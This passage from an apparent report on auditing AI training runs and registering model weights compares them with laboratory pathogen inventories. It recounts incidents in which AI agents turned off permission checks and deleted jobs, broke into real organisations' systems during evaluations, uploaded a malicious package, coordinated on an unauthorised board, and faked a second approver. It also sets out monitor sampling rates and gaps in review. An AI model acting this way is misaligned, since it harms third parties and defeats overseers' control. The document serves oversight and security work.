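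Training involves an enormous number of such sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics chip may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers one after another. Chips also differ in how they handle very small numbers and in the random numbers they produce from the same seed. Many training programs have a "deterministic" mode, but it makes results repeatable only on the same machine with the same software.

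Donaghy and colleagues wrote replacement operations that add numbers in a fixed order and handle the other cases the same way on every chip, though they run somewhat slower. They also fixed the order of the data, which usually changes with the number of machines in the cluster. With these tools they trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a chosen step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

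Xia and colleagues settled for exact repetition on the same type of chip with the same software. They reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried, bit for bit, across models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. However, the deterministic mode slowed training. With all the recording included, the 7-billion-parameter model took 13 to 50 percent longer to train, depending on the length of the text in each example. Hashing and sealing the records accounted for less than 1 percent. A developer using this approach also has to keep matching chips and software for as long as it may want to replay the run.

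The less demanding alternative is to accept results that are close but not identical. Donaghy and colleagues object that this could miss a backdoor, since a few data points may be enough to create one. That objection is strong if the trainer may be dishonest, but a close match would probably be enough to catch careless errors in the records, such as the wrong parent model or dataset.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

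Frequent checkpoints make replay faster because the auditor has fewer steps to repeat, but they take up more storage. Xia and colleagues calculated the trade-off for a 200-step LoRA run in which each checkpoint takes up 39 megabytes:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints, including the first | Storage | Average steps repeated per check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 21 | 0.82 GB | 5.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.20 GB | 25.5 |
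| 100 | 3 | 0.12 GB | 50.5 |

Even the most frequent of these schedules needs almost no storage for adapters, but fine-tuning all the weights of a large model needs much more. For a model with one trillion parameters, a checkpoint containing the weights and two optimiser averages for each weight, all at 16 bits, takes up 6 TB, so 21 checkpoints would take up 126 TB.

Each of those checkpoints would also be a full copy of a dangerous model, so it would need its own entry in the register and could be stolen. Shavit's proposal requires the owner to keep checkpoints until an inspector has examined them. It makes sense for a developer checking its own runs to do the replay soon after training ends, then delete the intermediate copies and keep their hashes.

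The auditor's access is a further risk. ReplayAudit gives the auditor the training data and the model's state, so outside auditors would also have access to the weights. Shavit proposes that they work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, where they could run agreed checks without seeing the data or taking anything away.

### Runs that nobody declared

Replay starts from a declared run, so it can't reveal an undeclared one. If a developer declares 100 runs, an auditor could reproduce every step of them and still miss another 50 that have no record. Replay also doesn't show that a declared run was harmless. If a trainer openly declares harmful data and trains on it correctly, the replay matches perfectly, so Xia and colleagues exclude this case.

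Shavit's snapshots could help with undeclared runs because the chips would take them whether or not anyone had recorded the job. But Shavit designed the system for large training runs and says it does not apply to small-scale training. His example uses an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a 24-hour job on 8 chips has a 55 percent chance of producing at least one snapshot, while a six-minute job on one chip has a 0.04 percent chance.

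Hourly snapshots would almost certainly capture the larger job and would raise the chance of capturing the six-minute job to about 10 percent. But at 20 GB each, hourly snapshots from 10,000 chips would take up 4.8 million GB a day, compared with 20,000 GB at Shavit's rate. Each snapshot also briefly stops the chip, and firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Shavit presents the system as a design with unsolved problems, and many existing chips lack the security features it needs.

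The access log is more useful for finding small runs, because a fine-tuning job has to load its parent's weights however few chip-hours it uses. If the storage service records a training server reading W-312 and no run record lists W-312 as a parent at that time, the developer has found either an undeclared run or some other use that needs explaining. This check can miss a run that uses a cached copy of the weights.

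People may also know about runs that left no record. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI development, and note that these methods have strong precedent. A developer could regularly ask its researchers which models they have made and compare their answers with the run records.

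## Documented gaps in AI developers' and cloud providers' records

Incidents at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 exposed gaps in records, mostly records of how people and AI agents used models. None of the cases below is a known theft of weights, but they matter for weight access because a log of weight reads relies on the same sorts of settings, searches and staff decisions. Anthropic disclosed most of the cases itself, so their number partly reflects its willingness to publish and doesn't show that its records are worse than other companies'.

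The cases can be sorted by which of the five conditions for a usable record failed:

| How the record failed | Case | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged the activity | Agents deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster | The event produced a record |
| One setting turned off a safeguard and its log | Contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models | The event produced a record |
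| Monitors examined only a sample | Anthropic's staff and agents used its models internally | An investigator can find the record |
| A search overlooked some records | Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests | An investigator can find the record |
| The record did not readily identify who was responsible | Contractors obtained an access key, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The record identifies a real actor |

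No one has reported altered records in these cases. A hash chain would have stayed intact, so stronger tamper detection would not have closed the gaps.

### Activity that nobody logged

An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended assignment on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging that employee's use of AI nor covering it with automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only because of the deletion, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a summary by a security blogger.

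Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted others by mistake. The missing jobs are evidence of the deletion, but Anthropic has no monitoring record to confirm what the agent intended.

The company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing its permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, so another agent could cause damage there without leaving a record of its reasoning.

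If the agent had copied a checkpoint instead of deleting jobs, nothing would have gone missing, and staff might never have found out. A storage service that logged every read would have recorded the copy even if no one was logging the employee's conversations with the agent. This is a good reason to log access to the weights themselves instead of relying on a list of monitored users.

### A safeguard and its log behind one switch

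Anthropic uses outside contractors, hired through vendors, to give feedback on its models' answers. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026. In those eleven months, about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

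*AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces the gap to a setting that Anthropic had intended for internal testing. The setting turned off both the blocking and the log of the classifiers' warnings. Conversations that should have triggered a warning therefore went through without one, and nobody received them for review.

Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations, so it could review them later. It had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search them for signs of misuse. Excluding red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers, the model flagged 62 conversations. Staff read these and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. However, the review could only replace the missing warnings with a different model's judgement, made months later, when it was too late to block anything.

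Anthropic also reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 contractors is an average of 2,660 each, so many of them probably had sustained contact with the models. To support its argument, Anthropic would need to know how many exchanges each contractor had and on what subjects. It may be able to work this out from the transcripts, if they identify individual contractors.

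The gap also affected Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low" without considering the contractors' traffic. Anthropic has since changed that rating to "low".

Simply counting the classifier's warnings might have exposed the fault much earlier. Some of the contractors' conversations were red-teaming, which should have triggered at least a few warnings, so month after month with none would have been suspicious.

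The same design mistake could affect weights. If a test setting turned off both the requirement for a second person's approval and the log of requests, staff could read checkpoints without approval, and no record would show that the requirement was off. Developers can avoid this by giving each safeguard and its log separate settings and recording changes to both in a system that neither setting controls.

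### Logged traffic that monitors did not examine

A log entry helps to stop an incident only if someone, or some program, examines it. Anthropic uses AI models to monitor its internal AI traffic after the event, but they do not read all of it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reproduces the company's description of the system in August 2026. Sampling rates depend on the type of traffic:

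| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---:|
| Answers with written-out reasoning from the most common agent software | Answer only | 100% |
| Other answers with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
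| All traffic | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, not consistently |

The rates apply to most internal users. If the answer-only monitor raises an alert, the monitor that reads both prompts and answers also examines the flagged traffic. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from the monitoring but still logs most of that traffic.

The share of logged requests that a company examines does not affect how complete its log is. If a company logs every request and examines 0.2 percent of them, the log is still 100 percent complete, because an investigator could later read any entry. A developer should therefore measure the share of events it logs separately from the share it examines.

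The chance that a monitor examines at least one of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where *p* is the sampling rate and the monitor chooses each request independently. For the rates in the table, this gives:

| Sampling rate | 1 request | 10 requests | 100 requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

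Sampling works fairly well for detecting an agent that misbehaves repeatedly over many hours, but poorly for monitoring access to weights. A thief may need to read a checkpoint only once, and sampling at 0.2 percent would miss that read 499 times out of 500. Full reads by people should be rare enough that a developer can examine every one.

Even if the monitor flags the right request, the alert may not reach a person. A second stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories, or sequences of an agent's steps, each week. According to thezvi, the filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, which would turn 10,000 into about 54. In two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts. The researchers would have far too much to read without a filter, but using one could cause them to miss many incidents.

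A staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the ones the company already knew about, which thezvi points out is not especially reassuring.

thezvi also objects to leaving any type of traffic entirely unmonitored, even if it looks harmless, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. This seems right, and it would be fairly cheap. Anthropic's 0.02 percent sample of all traffic goes some way towards it, but the company says the coverage is inconsistent.

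On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. Some internal use remains outside this monitoring, and the announcement gives no new sampling rates. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which might have helped with the deleted jobs.

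In the same announcement, Anthropic admits that its earlier monitoring had largely not covered evaluations, the tests that companies run to see what a model can do. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Transcripts that a search missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models to break into fictional companies' systems inside a closed environment that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

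Anthropic had transcripts of all this but began searching them only two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July 2026. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents within a day. The earliest was from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

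In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, makes the harsher criticism that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring at the time, since Anthropic searched only after another company's disclosure prompted it to. But the search was quick because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

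The first search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic found a fourth incident in these transcripts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, and the incident had gone undetected for about seven months, longer than any of the other three.

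The company then searched much more widely, in two stages:

1. A program scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. They included tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and logs from sub-agents.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, that the first stage had picked out.

The search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first one. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

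Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The staff also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search, so it may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones. Claude never reviewed the other 98 percent of transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the first stage detecting signs of internet access.

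A developer investigating a leak could make a similar mistake by searching the access log only for a checkpoint's usual name, since some entries might identify a copy by an old name or by its location. The register should list every copy and derived model to search for. The developer can then compare the results with network records, which do not depend on the choice of search terms. In Anthropic's tests, a record of outbound connections from a supposedly closed environment could have revealed the problem without anyone reading a transcript.

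### When a record's explanation misleads the reader

People and monitors can also draw the wrong conclusion from the right record. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that the internet connection was real.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the behaviour. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught it reliably. A new offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

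In July, Anthropic's analysts described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. It had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and Mythos 5 mostly continued the attack even when the signs of a real internet connection were clearer, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

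Human reviewers can also be too ready to accept an innocent explanation. Anthropic reports that staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Requests to read weights include a stated purpose, which may be mistaken or dishonest, so reviewers should check it against what happened next. If an employee asked to read a checkpoint for a safety test, a test should have run on an approved machine soon afterwards. Even if the request was convincing, a read that sent the whole file somewhere else needs an explanation.

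### How long the records last

Both of Anthropic's large retrospective searches relied on months-old transcripts. If the company had deleted the contractors' conversations after 30 days, only the last of the eleven months would have remained when the gap ended. If use was even over that period, that would be about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, or 9 percent. The transcript of the January break-in would have disappeared about six months before anyone looked for it.

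Anthropic is moving towards keeping records of customer data from its most capable models for 30 days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two reasons. Someone planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon may make a series of requests that each look harmless, so the company has to examine them together. An intruder may also use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and Anthropic says it caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

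The change will affect customers who have chosen zero retention, which means the company does not keep their conversations. These customers have good reasons to object, especially if they handle medical or legal information. Thirty days is also too short for problems that take months to discover, as the January incident did.

Records of weight access contain no customers' conversations and take up little space, so a developer could keep them for years. The retention period should be longer than a theft might plausibly go undiscovered. Every system that supplies evidence needs a long enough retention period, because an investigator who has the storage log for March but not the approvals cannot compare the two.

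### Entries that do not identify a person

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It reports that the contractors did not access any model weights or customer data.

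The company could trace the access to contractors at particular vendors and establish roughly how long it lasted. But an API key, like a shared account, does not identify the person using it. To find that person, an investigator would also need evidence such as the vendor's sign-in records or the machine's address.

The response took ninety minutes, about 0.4 percent of two weeks, so nearly all of the exposure came before Anthropic learned of the problem. Two weeks would be ample time to copy even a very large file of model weights. A key that expires after an hour and works only from one approved machine would narrow the list of possible users and limit how long a thief could use it.

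Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

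METR's August 2026 report on the agents' part in the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR used the surviving messages to study how the agents had worked together, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

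A log entry that named only the model or the evaluation would not have distinguished those 700 agents from the other 500. Each agent needs its own identifier, linked to the agent that started it and the person who started the whole job. Agents that read weights through a shared service account need the same.

Outsiders may see the effects of an incident without being able to trace them to their source. PyPI's security systems automatically removed a malicious package from Anthropic's model Mythos 5 after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic discovered the model's involvement only when it searched its transcripts in July.

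In another set of tests, investigators could attribute the actions more precisely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, models took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. The institute attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

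Anthropic had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published its August Risk Report, so it had to assess its model's behaviour from another organisation's account. A developer also depends on another organisation's account when it relies on a cloud provider for records of who accessed the machines that hold its weights. Contracts with evaluators and cloud providers should therefore specify which records to keep, for how long, and how soon after an incident the developer can see them.

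In one of the institute's runs, an agent used a second account it controlled to make a harmful software change look as if someone else had approved it. An approval record with two account names therefore does not prove that two people took part. For weight access, the approval system should confirm that the accounts belong to different employees and that the second employee was present, for example by requiring a physical security key.

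### From model use to weight access

Anthropic already treats access to weights differently from ordinary use of its models. Its published history of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes security plans from October 2024. The plans called for a second employee's approval, centralised logs, temporary access to weights, and both manual and automated monitoring of that access. They also included decoy weights that would trigger an alarm if someone tried to open them. The company described the plans as non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

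In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and expanded its monitoring of activity on individual machines. Its announcement does not give the number of accounts before or after the reduction.

Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts for four incidents, whereas a developer that restricts access to weights may have to examine only dozens of staff reads a month.

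When the classifiers' warnings were missing, Anthropic could run another classifier over the stored conversations. A missing log entry for a read of the weights could be harder to recover, because the read leaves no transcript to search. The developer would have to rely on a record made elsewhere.

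## How high-containment laboratories count pathogen stocks, and how this compares

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens kept registers of their stocks long before AI developers had weights to protect, and some of their failures are well documented. They store most samples in vials, usually in freezers, and staff check the vials against a list. The strictest US rules cover select agents, which are pathogens and toxins the government regulates because they could threaten public health or agriculture. Anyone who holds them must register with the government, and inspectors may visit without notice.

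### What the US rules require

The rules on records are in section 73.17 of eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. Matching rules cover agents that threaten animals, in eCFR's *Records*, and agents that threaten plants. As of August 2026, a laboratory must keep an "accurate, current inventory" of its toxins and of the pathogens it holds in long-term storage:

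| What the inventory must state | Pathogens in long-term storage | Toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Name and characteristics, such as the strain | Yes | Yes |
| Amount received from another organisation, with date and source | Yes | Yes |
| Building, room and freezer | Yes | Yes |
| Who took it out of storage and returned it, and when | Yes | Yes, with the amount |
| Purpose of use | Yes | Yes, with the amount, date and user |
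| Current amount | No | Yes |
| What finally happened to it | Yes | If destroyed, the amount, the date and who did it |

The laboratory must also record every entry to an area that contains select agents, with the person's name, the name of any escort, and the date and time. The entry record does not have to show when people left or what they handled. Among other records, the laboratory must also keep a list of everyone with government approval for access and a written explanation of any discrepancy. It must keep all of these records, including the inventory, for three years.

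Cultures in current use, called working stock, are exempt from the inventory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022) classifies a pathogen as working stock if it is part of an ongoing experiment, if staff use it often or if they will store it only briefly, with 30 days as an example of a cut-off. Working stock must still stay in a registered location, and only approved people may handle it. The laboratory should also be able to explain why it classified the material this way.

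The exemption has a practical justification. A researcher might grow a dozen dishes from one vial on Monday and destroy ten by Friday, so a list of dishes would soon be out of date. Toxins, which do not multiply, have no such exemption, and the laboratory must record how much remains in each vial after every use.

French laboratories need authorisation to hold highly pathogenic microorganisms and toxins. Seven of the 18 high-containment laboratories at the Institut Pasteur in Paris had it in 2014, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. French regulations required an inventory every year, so in principle a missing vial would go unnoticed for a year at most. Section 73.17 requires a current inventory but sets no interval for checking it against what is in the freezers.

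### How a physical inventory works

The US records rule does not prescribe a way of counting. A laboratory might check one freezer like this:

1. A staff member prints the inventory for the freezer, and the team stops anyone from moving vials until the count is over.
2. The team takes out the freezer map, a plan that shows which shelf, rack and box should contain each vial.
3. One person opens a box and scans each vial's barcode while another notes its position. Old vials may have only a handwritten label, which someone has to read and type in.
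4. The team compares the scans with the list in both directions, looking for every listed vial in the box and looking up every vial from the box on the list.
5. Staff try to explain each difference. The vial may be in the next box, someone may have mistyped its number, or a colleague may have used it up without recording the fact.
6. If nobody can find a vial, the laboratory reports it as lost.

A laboratory in the United States must report a loss or theft to the authorities immediately, even if it later recovers the material. The report must estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared, and the laboratory must submit a fuller form within seven days. If the movement records don't help show when a vial disappeared, the laboratory can only say that it happened between two counts.

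Scanning barcodes can reveal discrepancies that counting vials misses. Suppose a box contains 16 vials, as it should, but one is unlisted and a listed one is missing. A count would give the correct total, while a scan would reveal both discrepancies. The Federal Select Agent Program lets laboratories group some animal samples, such as 14 vials of lung tissue from mice in the same experiment, under a single number. This saves labelling, but the laboratory can then check only the group's total.

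After a count, staff can seal a box of rarely used samples with tamper-evident tape. In advice that supplements its guidance, the Federal Select Agent Program allows a laboratory's own auditors to check the seal instead of recounting the vials. Government inspectors may still have any box opened and count its contents one by one.

### Vials that nobody had listed

In January 2009, a spot check at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box where the inventory listed 16. The check was part of a security programme that the Army had tightened after the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax attacks to a scientist at the institute, whose attorney maintained his innocence.

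The institute's commander ordered a search of all 335 freezers and refrigerators, which took 16 weeks. CIDRAP's *Army lab inventoried, suspected plague in Libya, food safety bill advances* (2009) reports that the Army had suspended most of the institute's work with select agents in early February. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* reports that the search found more than 9,200 vials that were not on the institute's inventory of about 70,000 items. Some of these vials contained the agents of Ebola, plague and anthrax.

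These figures give an unusually direct measurement of how complete a register was:

70,000 / (70,000 + 9,200) = 0.88, or 88 percent.

The true figure may have been lower, because the search could have missed some vials. The institute's inventory control officer said vials were small enough to overlook in a large freezer and that ice could cover them.

Most of the unlisted vials had belonged to researchers who had retired or left since 1943, and some held blood serum from the time of the Korean War. Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* quotes a memo the commander wrote before the search, in which he said it was highly probable that more unlisted vials existed. He blamed them on accounting errors, transcription errors and stock that nobody had reassigned when an employee left. The institute destroyed about half of what it found and added the useful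 samples to its database.

The institute also reported that none of the 70,000 listed items was missing, so checking only for listed items would have revealed no problem. Staff found the 9,200 unlisted vials because they started with the freezers and looked for matching records. Until then, a thief could have taken any of those vials without creating a discrepancy.

Four other Army research centres found no discrepancies in their checks and did not do full searches. A clean spot check is fairly weak evidence that an inventory is accurate, since it may have missed the boxes with discrepancies. Fort Detrick found its problem through a single box that happened to contain four extra vials.

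### Vials that nobody could find

During its annual inventory in early 2014, the Institut Pasteur could not find 2,349 tubes containing fragments of the SARS virus. It told the French regulator on 8 April. Inspectors could not find the tubes either, but they found "dysfunction" in how the laboratory tracked its material, according to Medical Xpress' *French lab shut after losing SARS virus samples* (2014). The regulator suspended the laboratory's work and ordered a tube-by-tube inventory of all the institute's material.

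The institute maintained that the tubes could not infect anyone. Its director told Le Quotidien du Médecin that independent experts had confirmed this, and that staff had most likely destroyed the tubes by accident while moving them between freezers during a thaw in 2012. The health minister gave a similar explanation in the newspaper's *Le SRAS égaré de Pasteur, pas dangereux, selon Touraine* (2014), and said nobody had recorded the destruction. If they were right about the date, the tubes were gone for more than a year before anyone noticed, despite the annual inventory.

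In a similar case in Australia, Queensland's health minister told the state parliament in December 2024 that a public laboratory could not account for up to 323 vials of infectious virus samples (Nicholls 2024, *Virology Laboratory, Biosecurity Breach Investigation*). Almost 100 contained Hendra virus, which can be deadly. Barton, in *Infectious virus samples missing after state lab bungle*, reports that the vials seemed to have disappeared in 2021 and that someone had moved them without the right paperwork. Slattery (2024), in *Investigation launched into Queensland lab breach*, links the loss to a freezer breakdown. The laboratory discovered the problem in August 2023, 16 months before the public disclosure (Queensland Government 2024, *Crisafulli Government launches Part 9 Investigation into Virology Laboratory breach*).

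An independent investigation concluded that the samples were unlikely to have been lost or stolen. Queensland Health's *Investigation into Public Health Virology Laboratory* attributes the problem to poor record-keeping. Investigators may be unable to reach a firmer conclusion when the records that could have settled the question are poor.

All three cases involve moving samples between freezers. Fort Detrick's deputy commander said that vials there had moved from one freezer to another over the years. Moving samples when a freezer breaks down is especially risky, because staff are trying to save them before they thaw and may leave the paperwork until later.

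Unrecorded disposal is another common problem. In 2008, Fort Detrick noticed that three vials of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus were missing, and Army investigators concluded that someone had probably used them up without updating the database. In the Federal Register (2017), the US health department reported that federal inspectors had found some other registered laboratories that did not record when they had used up or destroyed a pathogen, which made their inventories harder to check. The department therefore began requiring laboratories to record what finally happened to each stored pathogen. One commenter objected to the extra work, but the department replied that laboratories could put the information in the spreadsheets they already kept.

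The Queensland case also shows that three years can be too short a time to keep records. Queensland Health commissioned its investigation on 5 December 2024. By then, a laboratory following the US three-year minimum could have discarded its records from before 5 December 2021, including those from most of the year in which the vials apparently disappeared.

### Why a full count does not rule out theft

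Counting vials would not reveal the theft of a tiny amount from one of them, because the vial stays in the freezer and the loss is too small to detect. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that a person can start a new culture with a single microorganism and grow a large volume in hours or a day. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, or 20 divisions.

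Ordinary research has the same effect on the count. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance gives the example of a researcher who takes out a vial, uses it to start several cultures and puts it back. The freezer contains the same number of vials before and after, so the count doesn't show what the researcher grew or where it went.

The Council concluded that too much reliance on counting vials "leads to false security". It recommended that the government stop requiring counts of living agents, except when one laboratory sends material to another. Laboratories would instead record which agents they had, where they kept them, who had access and when, and what they intended to do with them. The Council wanted the records to cover working cultures as well as stored ones. For toxins, it accepted records of quantity.

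The current US rule partly fits this advice. For pathogens, it requires laboratories to record the quantity received but not to keep a running total. Under the guidance, however, laboratories should account for each vial in long-term storage, and inspectors may check the count. The inventory does not include working cultures.

The Council contrasts pathogens with nuclear material, for which accounting by quantity makes much more sense. A nuclear facility adds its receipts to its opening stock, then subtracts its shipments and its closing stock. If it starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20, ships 15 and ends with 104.8, then 0.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Part of that may be measurement error, but the method works because mass is conserved, so anyone who takes material leaves less behind. Pathogens can regrow and people can copy files, so for these the balance could be zero even after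 a theft.

### The case for counting anyway

When US regulators proposed new rules in 2016, they asked how a laboratory could know that someone had stolen or lost a select agent without first having an accurate inventory. This is the main question for the Council's side of the argument. The regulators also asked for ideas on detecting theft from within a stored container.

The Federal Register describes three proposals made in reply. The first was for inspectors to review the records and accept the responsible scientists' word that they were accurate. The second was to continue using tamper-evident containers, so that staff would not have to remove, thaw and measure each vial. The third was dual authentication combined with regular inventory reviews. All three still relied on some record of what the laboratory held, so none really answered the regulators' first question. The department kept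 the inventory requirement and said it would continue to consider alternatives.

*Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024), from ASPR, part of the US health department, recommends an accurate and current inventory of infectious agents and toxins in general, not only select agents. It closely follows the earlier advice for select agents.

Fort Detrick is good evidence for counting vials. The search there began because a spot check found 20 vials in a box that should have held 16. If the inventory had recorded only which virus was in the box, as the Council recommended that year, the spot check might have found nothing wrong. A search for agents missing from the inventory could have uncovered some of the other vials without a count, but the institute would have needed another reason to start that search.

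Seals address the Council's objection more directly. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the box since the last count, and so that nobody has taken even a tiny sample. That evidence is only as good as the laboratory's ability to notice a replaced seal, and seals are impractical for boxes that staff open every day.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Counting can uncover abandoned vials and show that a whole vial is missing, which is reason enough to keep counting. But the Council is right that a correct count is very little evidence that no one has taken a sample.

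### How this compares with a register of weights

**Working copies.** The laboratory exemption would be a bad one for AI developers to adopt. The team in the earlier toxin example planned to delete its fine-tuned model within a week, so a 30-day rule would treat the model as working stock and require no entry. The exemption is reasonable for laboratories because a person would have to list every dish, but software can register a checkpoint automatically. The closest digital equivalent to a dish is probably a copy in a server's memory.

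A developer can count its stored copies of model weights much more often than a laboratory can count vials. Fort Detrick needed 16 weeks to search its freezers, while a program can scan storage every day. The program can also verify each file's contents by checking its hash, whereas a laboratory that scans a tube's barcode would still have to test the contents to confirm that the label was right.

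Undetected copying is a worse problem for weights than for pathogens, because a copied file is complete from the start, whereas a thief with a few stolen bacteria still needs the skill and equipment to grow them. The file's size gives the developer one advantage. A terabyte leaving the network may show up in records of outbound traffic, but a microscopic sample is too small to detect by weight at a laboratory's exit.

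The weights of an unreleased model also come only from the developer that trained them, so a perfect register of weights would cover every legitimate source of the model. A perfect inventory of laboratory stocks would not cover every source of a pathogen, because many pathogens occur in nature, and the select agent rules exclude those that nobody has collected or cultivated.

A developer should expect its first full scan to find unlisted copies, as Fort Detrick's search found unlisted vials. If the scan finds none, the developer should check that the scanner works. It should pay particular attention to staff departures, which accounted for most of the institute's unlisted vials, and to moves between storage systems. Scanning both systems before and after a migration would show whether any copies had disappeared or stayed behind in the old one, and is easier than reconstructing the move two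 years later.

The select agent rules treat modified material more strictly than a typical AI capability threshold does. A genetically modified select agent remains regulated by default. A laboratory that thinks a weakened strain is harmless can apply for an exclusion but must supply scientific evidence. If someone later restores the strain's virulence, the rules apply again. A developer could treat fine-tuned versions of a dangerous model the same way, keeping each one in the register of dangerous weights until someone has tested it and approved its removal. Further fine-tuning would put it back in the register.

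A person who wants to steal a vial usually has to enter the room, so investigators can use entry records as well as vial counts. Suppose a laboratory counts its vials on 1 March and 1 April and finds one missing. If 40 people entered during March, the entry records give investigators a starting list of 40 names, even if nobody recorded removing the vial. The records would also include anyone who entered to take a small sample from a vial, but no vial would be missing to prompt an investigation.

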